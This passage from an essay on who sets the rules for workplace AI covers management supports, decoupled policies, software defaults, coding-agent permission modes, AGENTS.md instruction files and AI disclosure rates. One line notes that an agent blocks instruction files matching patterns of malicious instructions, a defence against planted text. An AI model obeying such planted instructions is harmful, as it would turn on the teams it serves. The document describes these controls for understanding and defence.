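- Training continued after the launch, with workshops and group sessions for trying out prompts. Staff had clear documentation practices, and important projects had their own technical experts. LegalCo trained people at the start and offered little afterwards.
- Staff had shared scoring guides for judging AI output and forums where they could compare what they had learned.
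- A formal process screened projects for risk, and technical staff helped fit the tools into existing systems. LegalCo had little that compared with this.
- Work on AI counted. It was part of people's job responsibilities and performance evaluations, and it could help them win promotion or publish. Many participants at LegalCo said that the same work was invisible in their reviews and pay.

The comparison does not establish cause in the way that the Copilot licences did. It covers two organisations, and the four supports were introduced together, so nobody can tell whether the scoring guides mattered more than the promotions. The two professions also differ in ways that are hard to adjust for. A doctor at an academic medical centre can advance by publishing a paper about a new tool, while a corporate law firm typically earns its money by billing clients for lawyers' time. Orlikowski found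 the same obstacle among consultants who would not spend unbillable hours learning Notes. But management largely decides pay and promotion, so much of the managerial view holds even if these differences explain the result.

The comparison is also about rules, since a scoring guide defines what counts as good enough and risk screening determines which uses may go ahead. Management at NE Health gave experts time and forums to work these out together, so the work-group view and the managerial view describe different parts of the same process there. It is less clear what happened at LegalCo after people dropped out. A lawyer who stopped attending test sessions could have kept using a chatbot alone, and management would not have seen any habits that formed that way.

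### When staff obey formal rules

Managers can also write rules, and Gouldner's study of a gypsum plant suggests when staff will follow them. He distinguished three patterns of bureaucracy, which differ in how far workers and management accept the rules, according to Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy*.

In a mock bureaucracy, neither managers nor workers accept the rule and nobody enforces it, usually because it came from outside or above. The plant had a no-smoking rule that its insurers wanted, and managers and workers both ignored it until an inspector was due. In a representative bureaucracy, both sides think the rule is worthwhile, so management enforces it and workers obey it. Gouldner's example was the plant's safety programme. In a punishment-centred bureaucracy, one side forces the rule on the other, which resists. Management imposed rules against absence on workers,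 and workers used their union to make managers follow a procedure for filling vacancies.

The Victorian department's policy on acceptable use of technology came close to the mock pattern for ChatGPT, since no one enforced it until a report went wrong. Employees respond to punishment, but not always as management wants. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) report that when a Chinese medical-device company threatened to fine employees who sent its AI assistant fewer than 200 queries a month, 31% of the queries were repeated or off-task.

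If Gouldner was right, staff should follow an AI rule when they can see what it protects. They would probably follow a rule against pasting in clients' names, because most professionals already feel bound to keep clients' secrets. But they would probably ignore a ban on all AI if they believed it added an hour to their workday and protected nobody.

A British membership organisation has tried to move from AI rules imposed from above to rules made jointly. CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, published the case and calls the organisation MemberOrg. In 2023 MemberOrg's legal team wrote guidelines on AI and shared them with senior leaders, but staff had no part in drafting them. The CIPD account describes the guidelines as a "panic response" to the spread of chatbots. Each employee had to judge accuracy, confidentiality and intellectual property risks, and the guidelines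 gave no examples from the organisation's usual work.

MemberOrg bought no AI licences, but a survey found that two-thirds of its staff used general-purpose AI tools in their daily work. Some had built their own agents to estimate fees or redirect email. Others avoided AI altogether because they were afraid of breaking the rules. The vague guidelines therefore seem to have held back cautious employees but done little to restrain the adventurous ones, who were presumably taking more risks.

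In September 2025 about half of the staff attended a half-day workshop that MemberOrg ran with the Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation. In an anonymous poll, 47% of participants said they referred to the guidelines. Staff found the guidelines too abstract and complained that they left out environmental sustainability, one of the organisation's stated values. They wanted practical guidance that applied to everyone, and safe places to experiment.

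MemberOrg then chose Microsoft Copilot as its vetted tool and decided to give everyone a licence and training. It planned weekly drop-in sessions for solving problems together, a checklist for assessing new uses, and revised guidelines that staff could comment on. The five-person working group that led the project, mostly senior leaders, became a permanent forum for decisions about AI.

Staff had only a limited part in making the rules, since senior people chose the tool and kept the final say. It is too early to know whether the approach worked. The account comes from organisations that took part in the project, and it describes enthusiasm and momentum but not whether staff now consult the revised guidelines. It also gives no later poll to compare with the 47% figure. The case is better evidence of why a rule written without staff failed than of what happens when staff help to write one.

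### Use is easier to manage than care

The main objection to the managerial view is that its best evidence covers only how much people use AI and which projects last. Humlum and Vestergaard asked whether people used chatbots and what they gained. Dillon and colleagues could see when someone opened Copilot, but not what they were working on. Kellogg's team counted the tools in use and the experts who stayed. An employee who pastes confidential records into Copilot every day and never reads the answers would count as a success in the first two studies.

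Something like this follows from the principal-agent argument itself. Managers can most easily influence what they can measure, and careful reading is hard to measure. In Ouchi's grid, careful reading falls in the cell where a firm has to rely on shared values and the work group has the most influence. Monitoring AI use more closely does not solve the problem, because a log of prompts does not show whether anyone checked the replies.

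Managers may also have reasons not to look closely at how their staff use AI. A team manager is an agent as well as a principal, because they answer to someone too. If AI helps the team meet its deadlines, the manager gains little by asking how much checking was done. In large organisations, no single manager is in charge, which adds to the difficulty. *GenAI Adoption in Organizations* (2025), which draws on 19 interviews at a small online retailer and a large biotech company, found that the larger firm's formal commitments to AI remained out of line with what frontline staff did. The causes included fragmented authority, entrenched routines and decisions whose reasons were unclear.

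Some evidence suggests that managers affect the care staff take with AI as well as their use of it. NE Health's scoring guides and risk screening dealt with quality, although the published results do not include how many errors they caught. Humlum and Vestergaard also asked workers what new tasks AI had brought them. Ethics and compliance tasks were especially common among workers whose employers had trained them, while workplaces that only encouraged AI had a larger share of tasks such as drafting and generating ideas. This fits the idea that staff learn from their employer what AI is for and whether to worry about it. But it is a correlation between employers' initiatives and the tasks workers report, and the explanation may instead be that people whose jobs include compliance are more likely to receive training.

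Managers probably influence checking most through the time they allow for it. Staff at MemberOrg said that constantly checking AI output was monotonous and made them less vigilant. One member of its working group worried that tasks once left for the next quarter would now be scheduled for next week, and that people would come to expect the same speed from their colleagues. In the earlier example, an employee with no spare hour faces a much higher c, and will skip the check even if the manager traces most errors. None of these studies measured how much time employers allowed for checking.

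## The view that written AI policies are addressed to outsiders

Some managers have signed an AI policy without knowing how their staff check AI output. On this view, they did so mainly because a client, regulator, insurer or court might ask for one. These outsiders can rarely watch people work, so the document satisfies them and staff carry on much as before. The idea comes from institutional theory, a branch of sociology that explains organisations by what society expects of them.

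### Why organisations adopt rules they do not use

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why modern organisations have so many departments, programmes and procedures. Researchers who had studied organisations from the inside kept finding that staff broke rules, managers did not carry out their own decisions and inspections were too vague to control much. These findings conflicted with the usual explanation, that people need such structures to coordinate complex work.

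Meyer and Rowan's answer was legitimacy, meaning that people accept an organisation as properly run. Most people share ideas about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas myths, because people take them for granted whether or not they improve the work. Following them makes it easier for an organisation to get loans, grants and customers, and gives it a defence if something goes wrong. An organisation that ignores them may look negligent even if it does its work well.

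One of their examples was the No Smoking sign, which protects a building's owners from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it. The gypsum plant that Gouldner studied had such a rule because its insurers wanted it. Another example was economic analysis. Perhaps nobody reads or believes it, but managers whose plan fails can use it to show that they decided prudently. A law firm could use an AI policy in the same way after one of its lawyers cites a case that a chatbot invented.

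Rules that exist for outsiders tend to fit the work badly, because they are general while the work varies and because different outsiders may want incompatible things. One client may expect its law firm to cut fees by using AI, while another forbids the firm to put its documents into any chatbot. An organisation can refuse such rules, follow them rigidly, admit that they do not work or promise reform, but Meyer and Rowan thought all of these had serious drawbacks. The more stable solution is decoupling, in which managers keep the rule on paper and leave the work to professionals' judgement. They state goals vaguely, collect little information about results and turn inspections into formalities, since close checking would only publicise "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency".

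Decoupling depends on good faith. Clients assume that the firm does what its policy describes, managers assume that professionals do their jobs, and staff sort out problems among themselves to keep things running. Meyer and Rowan did not consider decoupling fraudulent, and they took no position on whether it is good for society.

They expected decoupling mostly where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A government can inspect a car and ban it, but it cannot as easily discredit a high school graduate. Legal advice and child protection reports are also harder for outsiders to judge than a car.

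Meyer and Rowan's article was theoretical, but later researchers found real cases, and *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews them. Managers at Swedish Rail expected a radical reform to cause near chaos and were surprised when it hardly affected the trains or the supervisors who ran them. When large American companies came under pressure to adopt long-term pay plans for chief executives, late adopters were less likely than early ones to put the plans into effect, apparently because the early adopters wanted the plans for their own reasons. AI policies may follow the same pattern. A company that wrote its policy after engineers leaked source code has more reason to enforce it than one that needed an answer for a client's questionnaire.

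### Why policies look alike

In 1983 DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, explained why organisations in the same field, such as hospitals or publishers, become more alike over time. They called this isomorphism and attributed it to three pressures:

- Coercive pressure comes from the state or from another organisation that has power over the first, such as a big customer that buys only from certified suppliers.
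- Mimetic pressure is the pull towards imitation when nobody is sure what works. Organisations copy others that look successful.
- Normative pressure comes from the professions. People with the same training take the same idea of good practice to every employer.

Several of these pressures can act at once. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells the case of WNET, a public television station in New York that lost much of its government funding under the Reagan administration. The station needed to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. It also hired consultants, who recommended replacing its many small, autonomous departments with more control from the top. WNET ended up looking like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went, because the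 firms spread a few organisational models across the country.

Powell (2023) summarised the argument in a lecture also called *The Iron Cage Revisited*. Fierce competition can make organisations alike without any of the three pressures. Where competition is weaker, organisations in a well-structured field may grow alike if they share a regulator, if success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or if professionals or certifiers are active among them. Law firms meet all of these conditions when they write AI policies. They answer to the same courts and professional bodies, they have little evidence about which policy prevents mistakes, and in 2024 the American Bar Association advised their managers to set clear policies on generative AI.

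### How a firm could get a policy without changing its work

Take an imaginary accounting firm with 300 staff, some of whom already paste clients' spreadsheets into a chatbot.

1. A large client sends a security questionnaire, and one of the questions is whether the firm has an AI policy. The firm's insurer asks the same thing at renewal. Both can check that a document exists, but neither asks what staff did last Tuesday.
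2. The compliance officer has a week to reply. She downloads a template from a professional association and puts the firm's name at the top. It covers what outsiders ask about, such as confidentiality, human review and accountability, but it has nothing specific on spreadsheets because its authors wrote it for any firm.
3. The template has a blank space for the members of an AI committee, so the firm names one. The members come from legal, IT and human resources. They meet every quarter, and none of them prepares tax returns.
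4. Staff receive the policy by email and click to confirm that they have read it. Their deadlines stay the same, so an accountant who saves two hours by pasting in a spreadsheet keeps doing it.
5. Nobody looks at the network logs. If they revealed that a third of staff were breaking the policy, the firm would have to discipline them, change the policy or give the client a less comfortable answer next year.

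The firm can now truthfully tell the client that it has an AI policy, and nobody had to plan a deception. Some decoupling is more deliberate. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers did it on purpose when outsiders knew much less than the firm about its conduct. Others drifted into it because outsiders' demands conflicted and managers read the situation differently. Better information for clients should help close the gap between policy and practice when managers are faking it, but it will do less when managers have not agreed on what the rule requires.

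A rule can also fail without having been written for outsiders, as MemberOrg's vague guidelines for its own staff did.

### How similar AI policies are

Newsrooms are a good comparison because many publish their AI rules. Becker, Simon and Crum (2023), in *Policies in Parallel?*, compared the policies of 52 news organisations in several countries and found many similarities, particularly on human oversight and on telling audiences about AI.

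Universities seem to fit this view less well. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, McDonald and colleagues (2024) read the guidance of 116 American research universities and found that 63% encouraged the use of generative AI and 41% gave detailed advice on using it in class. Sample syllabuses, which the universities' own teachers could copy, were available at 56%. Most of this guidance was about teaching, and rules for administrative staff might look different.

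An older study, *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), compared 84 statements of principle from companies, governments and other bodies. Such statements are further from daily work than staff policies. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, and most also covered fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But they differed a good deal on what these principles meant and how to put them into practice.

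AI policies therefore seem to be most alike in their general language and less alike in the details. Institutional theory predicts this, but we would expect it from common sense too. Chatbots make things up in every newsroom, so 52 editors who had never read each other's policies might all require a human check. Shared topics therefore don't show whether editors copied each other or used their own good judgement. Shared wording would be better evidence of copying, especially if several organisations had the same clause and it made no sense for them.

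Researchers outside AI have also struggled to measure similarity. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, they have used so many measures that it is hard to tell, even after three decades, how far organisations really grow alike. One study of British public bodies found that most complied with outside pressure but converged much less on a common practice. Another found that American schools were more alike in their upper administration than in the levels closer to teaching. If AI policies work the same way, comparing documents will exaggerate how similarly people work.

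### Rules that staff ignore and rules that do not help

In most research, decoupling means that people do not follow the rule. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished this from cases where people follow the rule but it does not achieve its purpose. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, use the names policy–practice decoupling and means–ends decoupling. Some invented examples show how the same AI rule can fail in either way:

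| Rule and its purpose | Policy–practice decoupling | Means–ends decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews AI drafts, to catch errors | Nobody reviews them | A reviewer skims each draft and signs it |
| Staff disclose AI use, so that readers know how far to trust a text | Nobody discloses it | Every document carries the same line, and readers stop noticing it |
| Staff take AI training, to learn the risks | Staff skip it | Staff click through the slides and pass the quiz |

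Bromley and Powell pointed out that organisations face growing pressure to follow their own policies. This should reduce policy–practice decoupling, but it does not make a useless rule useful. An employer can find staff who ignore a rule by checking logs or training records, but means–ends decoupling is harder to detect because those records are all in order. Researchers who study sustainability standards expect it to be most common where observers cannot easily tell what people are doing, what effect it has or how to measure the result. All three conditions apply to checking AI drafts. An auditor who demands proof of human review will probably get a signature on every document, though the reviewers may not have read any of them carefully.

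### When an empty rule gains force

A rule that nobody follows can still be enforced later. The model case is *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the sociologist Tim Hallett's study of an urban American elementary school. The school was committed to accountability on paper, but teachers ran their classrooms much as they liked. Then a new principal took accountability literally and began supervising their teaching closely. The teachers no longer knew what to expect, became distressed and turned against her.

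Hallett called this process recoupling. Cleckner and Hallett (2022) explain in *Inhabited Institutionalism* that it can cause uncertainty and conflict, and can even threaten an organisation's legitimacy if its members think the new practices are ineffective or insincere. Enforcing an old AI policy could cause similar trouble. If a team has pasted client data into a chatbot for a year and a new head of compliance starts enforcing a ban that was always in the policy, it will feel like a new rule to the team.

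In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber insurance of International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers alleged that the company used it only for its firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the cover. An employer who tells an insurer that staff follow an AI policy takes a similar risk if they do not.

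Regulators can also force a change, as OVIC did when it ordered the Victorian child protection department to block AI tools.

Inspections do not always show how people usually work, though. Duncan's article on American schools describes how principals carried out state-required teacher evaluations. To spare teachers stress, principals often let them put on a "dog and pony show", a lesson that matched district policy but not their usual teaching. Staff could do much the same during an AI audit if they knew the date in advance.

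Rules can also gain force inside an institution. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite research showing that American equal employment laws changed companies' structures first and their practices later, although companies strongly influenced what counted as compliance. They also describe a case study in which employees refused to accept decoupling that took them too far from their professional role. A lawyer who dislikes sending clients unread AI drafts can object more easily if the firm's policy already forbids it.

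### What the view predicts

If AI policies are mainly for outsiders, organisations in the same field should have similar ones, even where their staff do quite different work. Adopting a policy should also change behaviour little. Academic journals allow a direct test of that, because some adopted AI policies and others did not. Behaviour should change mainly after an outsider inspects the work, or when managers expect an inspection. This last prediction has some support in other areas. In a survey of 302 senior financial executives, which Boxenbaum and Jonsson also review, those under strong pressure from suppliers, customers or shareholders were more likely to use their company's ethics code in strategic decisions.

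Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers used chatbots far more when their employers encouraged it. This does not refute the view, because encouragement, training and a company chatbot are not written policies. MemberOrg is harder to reconcile with the view, because its guidelines did change behaviour, though mainly among its more cautious staff.

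## The view that the tools and their suppliers make the rules

On this view, what people do with AI depends mostly on what the software allows and what it does by default. The people who design and configure it therefore make most of the rules, whether or not they think of themselves as making rules. Staff at the imaginary accounting firm could confirm that they had read the AI policy and still paste spreadsheets into a chatbot, but they could not do so on the firm's computers if its network blocked the site.

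### Software as a regulator

The argument goes back to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. His *The Laws of Cyberspace* (1998) described four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, the market and "architecture", by which he meant the world as people find it. For AI at work, the counterparts are a policy with penalties, colleagues' expectations, the cost of a licence and the design of the software.

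Architecture constrains even people who have never heard of the rule, and it doesn't require anyone to catch offenders. In the earlier example of the unchecked draft, the employee's choice depended on q, the chance that the manager would trace an error. If the software refuses to accept a client's file, q no longer matters for that file.

Lessig developed the point in a magazine essay of January 2000, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*. The internet's basic protocols carried data without identifying the sender, which made online behaviour hard for governments to police. Lessig argued that programmers had built it that way and could build it differently, though many people thought this freedom was simply the internet's nature. "The code regulates," he wrote. "It implements values, or not." For example, a website that admits only adults could use a digital certificate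 that confirms a visitor's age and nothing else, or one that also hands over the visitor's name, address and occupation. Both keep children out, but only the first protects privacy, and whoever writes the code chooses between them.

### Five features that favour the individual

Cohen and Zalmanson (2025), in *Why Generative AI Isn’t Formalized (Yet)*, applied a similar idea to chatbots. From a field study at a large technology company, they identified five features that favour individual use over central control. Examples of each are easy to find, including several at Natural Intelligence, a Tel Aviv marketing company that let Zalmanson's research lab study it for almost a year. Globes interviewed Zalmanson and the company's chief technology officer, Lior Schachter, for *How AI can save employees 5-20 hours work per week* (2026).

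- Openness means that anyone can start. As Dillon and colleagues noted, generative AI needs no new equipment, so workers can bring it in without their employer's support. Lichtenberg (2025), in *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*, reported an MIT study that found workers using personal chatbot accounts at more than 90% of companies. That is a share of companies, so it does not show how many people at each one did so.
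- Contextualisation means that people fit the tool to themselves. One worker quoted in *Context Collapse* (2026) had trained a private assistant to be blunt, funny and a bit irreverent. At Natural Intelligence, employees were reluctant to share their prompts or copy other people's, which did not suit their persona.
- Functional generality means that one tool serves almost any task. Globes describes someone asking a chatbot about a piece of code and then asking how to tell the boss about leaving early. An employer can hardly write one rule that suits both, and a ban rules out both.
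- Rapid evolution means that the tool keeps changing. Natural Intelligence gave its programmers AI coding tools in 2023, with little measurable effect. In mid-2025 the models improved and opinion among the programmers turned. A 2023 rule about which code to leave to AI would have needed rewriting.
- Invisibility means that others do not see the use. Schachter said that managers bring dilemmas about their staff to the chatbot, and no more want people reading their chat history than looking inside their heads.

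These features usually leave each staff member to decide how to use AI, but they do not determine what staff may do with it. Cohen and Zalmanson call this combination of features a "personal-first orientation", and their study suggests that chatbot design is one reason so many habits form without management's involvement.

An employer can remove some of these features, as Natural Intelligence later did. In mid-2025 the company chose a single coding tool, Cursor, bought the enterprise version and cancelled its subscriptions to the others. Veteran programmers came to Schachter's office to complain. They could no longer choose their own tools, and management could now see their use. With everyone on one product, it could measure the share of the company's code that AI had written, which rose from about 20% in August 2025 to 53% the following January. This was a management decision, so it also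 supports the managerial view, but management carried it out by buying a differently designed product.

### Defaults, terms and updates

A default is what software does if the user changes nothing. Some of the most important defaults concern what happens to the text that people type. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked people with consumer accounts to choose whether it could train on their chats. It would keep chats for up to five years if the user agreed and for 30 days if the user declined. The change did not apply to business accounts. If two colleagues pasted the same paragraph into Claude, Anthropic could therefore keep one copy far longer than the other because of a setting that neither may remember choosing.

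Such terms can also change an employer's own rules. According to Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* (2025), companies dropped their blanket bans once the big AI firms offered products that could protect their intellectual property, and many leaders now push staff to use them. The supplier's contract led these employers to replace a total ban with a rule allowing only the protected product.

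Software updates can widen a permission that an employer gave long ago. When a supplier adds a chatbot to a word processor, staff who were allowed to use the word processor get the chatbot too, unless somebody notices and turns it off.

An AI agent's default settings determine what it may do without approval. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes the permission modes of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. In the default mode, the program asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode refuses any action that would normally need approval, and another skips the permission checks. A team can store shared settings with its code, but Anthropic does not let those settings switch a colleague's session into either of the two modes that the handbook describes as risky.

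Users decide much of what suppliers leave open. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a study of agents that analyse social science data, includes a settings file that let the agent edit files and run commands without asking for approval. The same file blocked web searches and downloads and barred the agent from reading folders containing passwords and access keys. These are rules in Lessig's sense, because the program enforces them regardless of the model's output.

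### Instruction files for coding agents

Software teams also write rules for agents in ordinary English, in a text file kept in the project's repository, the shared store of its code. The file is usually named AGENTS.md, an open format that many agents read, or CLAUDE.md, the format for Claude Code. It typically lists the commands that build and test the software, the coding conventions, and things the agent must not do.

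Suppose a developer notices that an agent keeps saving changes without testing them. She adds a line to the file telling it to run the tests before saving a change. Her colleagues receive the file along with the rest of the code. Whenever one of them starts the agent in that project, the program loads the file and gives the model her line along with the colleague's request, even if the colleague disagrees with the rule or doesn't know it exists. New employees normally learn a team's norms by watching others and being corrected, but this rule applies from their first session and stays in force until someone deletes it.

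Agents generally follow the instructions in these files. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents real programming tasks with and without instruction files. The agents used uv, a program for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of that gap may arise because projects that mention uv are the ones that rely on it. But agents also ran more tests and searched more files when they had an instruction file than when they did the same tasks without one. Following the instructions raised costs by over 20% on average without significantly improving the success rate.

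Agents are not guaranteed to follow the instructions in these files. Anthropic describes the files in its documentation as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents followed the instructions less reliably as a session went on. A team that needs a rule enforced has to use the program's settings instead.

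Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had instructions for coding agents, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Nearly all the instruction sets included at least one rule. The rules most often concerned code conventions, building the software and how the agent should work. This ranking is rough because AI models sorted the statements by subject, and a human reviewer agreed with them only about half the time. About 74% of the instructions gave no reason, which may make them hard to remove. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites evidence that instructions are easier to remove later when the reason for them is recorded.

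Other studies found that teams mostly wrote down what the agent needed to do the job. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, hand-labelled 332 files and found instructions on testing in 75.9% of them, but on security in only 14.8%. Of the 100 later edits they sampled, 66 added instructions and far fewer deleted any.

One person usually seems to be in charge of an agent instruction file. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found that the typical file had a single author and that 40.4% of files had only one recorded change. The second figure probably understates how often people revise the files, because it comes from a collection of changes that AI agents had submitted. Zarzycki, who used each project's own history, found that 81.8% of instruction sets had changed since their creation.

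Some projects keep separate instruction files for different agents, and the files can disagree. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections and found that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, an app that records where its users have been, the instructions in one file were to check JavaScript formatting with a program called Prettier, and those in the other were to use a rival, Biome. The formatting rule depended on which agent a developer used. Some of the divergence in the study may be deliberate, because half of the pairs covered different parts of a project.

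Suppliers write some of the text. Several agents can generate a first version of the instruction file on command. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) calls it "init fossilization" when nobody reviews that draft and it becomes the permanent configuration. Zarzycki found text typical of such generators in 15.8% of instruction sets. In 44 projects, the web framework Next.js had inserted a warning that its functions might differ from those in the model's training data.

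### Who holds the power

The supplier, the administrator and the first person to configure the tool each hold some of this power. The supplier decides which options exist, which one applies if nobody chooses, and whose rules count. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, shows that they treat instruction files differently. OpenAI's Codex joins the files it finds from the top folder down. OpenCode looks for several file names and uses the first it finds. Hermes blocks an entire file if it matches a pattern associated with malicious instructions.

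The supplier can also change which rules a tool follows. Claude Code ignored AGENTS.md until an update on 18 September 2026 made it read the file by default in projects that had no CLAUDE.md. Rules that a team had written for a different agent then began to apply to Claude as well, though the team had not changed them. According to Anthropic, if a developer adds a private notes file called CLAUDE.local.md to such a project, Claude stops reading the team's AGENTS.md in that developer's sessions unless the developer also changes a setting.

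An administrator can set rules for the whole organisation, but only through the controls the supplier provides. In Claude Code, an employer can install a central instruction file on every machine. Developers cannot exclude this file individually, as they can other instruction files, but they can start a session with all instruction files turned off. Anthropic therefore advises employers to use the central file for guidance and to enforce rules through managed settings, which the program applies whatever the model does.

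The first user has the least formal authority but may have the most influence on daily work, because the supplier does not know how a team tests its code and the administrator seldom has time to find out. Colleagues can edit what that person wrote, but few will if they never open the file.

Suppliers need customers, which limits their power. Employers that banned chatbots gave AI companies a reason to sell versions with better data protection, and Natural Intelligence could drop several products with a single decision. An individual employee has much less leverage over suppliers.

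### The same tool in different places

One objection to this view is that people use the same tool in different ways, as Barley found with CT scanners and Orlikowski with Notes. The medical centre and the law firm that MIT Sloan described also used similar technology very differently. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) describes differences between eleven teams within one software organisation, though only from what staff reported.

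Defenders of the design view can reply that few people change a default. The evidence on instruction files partly supports this. Among sets that still contained generator text, 82.4% were later edited, so people had added to the supplier's draft without replacing all of it. The files don't show how many other teams deleted the generated text altogether.

Suppliers' defaults also affect whether AI use is disclosed. By default, only some coding agents add a line to each saved change that credits the AI. Among projects with instruction files and at least one credited change in their latest 100, 88% had a credit to Claude. This partly reflects how many developers use Claude, but two teams that rely equally on AI can also look quite different to an outsider because their suppliers chose different defaults. Some teams override the default. In Zarzycki's census, 7.4% of the files with rules on the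 notes that accompany saved changes prohibited crediting the AI, while 3.5% required it.

The objection and the reply are mostly about different kinds of rule. A tool's design has the most influence over which tools staff can reach, where their text goes and what an agent may do without approval. It has much less influence over how often people use AI, which varied widely between firms with the same Copilot licence, and little over whether they check its work. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, points out that AI output is easy to reuse but its correctness and fit are often uncertain, so workers still have to decide what to document and justify. An agent can wait for a click before it runs a command, but the software cannot detect whether the person read the command.

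## Whether written policies and usage targets change what people do

Employers have tried to steer AI use with two kinds of formal rule. A policy tells staff what they may do with AI and what they must disclose, while a usage target tells them how much of it to use. The four views predict different results:

- If work groups make the rules, a policy should matter only where colleagues agree with it. Staff should meet a target they dislike with as little effort as possible.
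- If managers make the rules, policies and targets should both work when a manager who can reward or punish people cares about the result. They should change only what that manager can see.
- If policies are for outsiders, adopting one should change little. Targets should do more, because managers set them for their own staff.
- If tools and suppliers make the rules, a policy or target should matter when the software enforces it or counts the behaviour in question.

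All four views are consistent with a policy that changes nothing, so the evidence on policies mostly tests the common assumption that publishing a rule is enough to change what people do. The evidence on usage targets helps more in telling the views apart.

### Academic journals with and without AI policies

For *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), He and Bu read the AI policies of 5,114 journals in January 2025, all ranked in the top quarter of their fields. They also estimated how much AI-assisted writing appeared in 5.2 million papers that these journals had published since January 2021. About 70% of the journals had a policy. Of those with a policy, 3,556 let authors use AI if they declared it, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without a declaration.

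AI-assisted writing grew quickly from 2023 in both groups of journals, at rates that did not differ significantly. He and Bu got the same result when they compared journals in the same broad discipline, in the same group of countries, or with similar amounts of open-access publishing.

They did not try to identify individual AI-written papers. Instead they estimated the share of AI text in a whole group of abstracts from the adjectives in them, since chatbots use some adjectives far more than human authors do. The method treats the observed frequency of a word as a mixture:

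observed frequency = (1 − a) × human frequency + a × AI frequency

Here a is the share of AI text. If an adjective appears in 1% of human abstracts, 11% of AI abstracts and 3% of a journal's abstracts this year, then a is 0.2, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. The real calculation uses all the adjectives at once and finds the value of a that makes the observed frequencies most probable.

He and Bu checked the results with three other methods. Two also counted words, so it is reassuring but not surprising that they tracked the main estimate almost perfectly. The most independent check was the commercial detector ZeroGPT, which they ran on 30 abstracts a month. Its results rose with the main estimate but followed it less closely (a correlation of 0.66).

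The method may mistake the formulaic prose of some technical fields, or the habits of people writing in a second language, for AI text. It cannot distinguish an author who asked a chatbot to fix the grammar from one who asked it to write the abstract. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy. If a journal announced one in late 2024, most of its papers in the study came out before the policy existed, which would hide any effect. Papers also take months to get through review, which would delay any effect further.

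Judging these policies by the growth of AI writing also has a more basic problem. Of the policies that allowed AI, 96.8% allowed it for writing and editing, so most authors who used it broke no rule by doing so. The policies required disclosure.

The result on disclosure is much clearer. He and Bu obtained the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first months of 2025, but they estimated that by then about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. The true number of disclosures is somewhat higher because a few journals ask for them in the cover letter or submission system, where readers never see them, but this is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

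Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with policies. About 70% of all the journals had one, so this is roughly what we would expect if the policies made no difference. We can't rule out a modest effect with only 76 papers and no policy dates.

A journal also has much less control over its authors than an employer has over its staff. It doesn't pay them, cannot watch them write and rarely learns what they did. The journal evidence therefore shows that a disclosure rule does little when nobody can check compliance, and an employer's policy might do better.

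### Disclosure in newspapers

Newspapers employ many of their writers, and the newsroom policies that Becker and colleagues compared had similar rules on telling audiences about AI. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used an AI detector called Pangram to check 186,507 articles published by 1,528 US newspapers between June and September 2025. The detector flagged 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated.

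The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven of the authors had disclosed using AI. They also looked for each newspaper's AI policy. Twelve newspapers had published one that allowed AI, two had published a ban, and 186 had no public policy.

These numbers are weaker evidence about whether policies work than they seem, because most of the newspapers had no visible rule to break. But every newspaper in the sample had a flagged article and only seven authors disclosed anything, so at least five of the twelve newspapers that allowed AI must have run a flagged article without the author disclosing it. The two newspapers with bans had one flagged article each, which is too few to prove anything about bans, particularly as a detector can be wrong.

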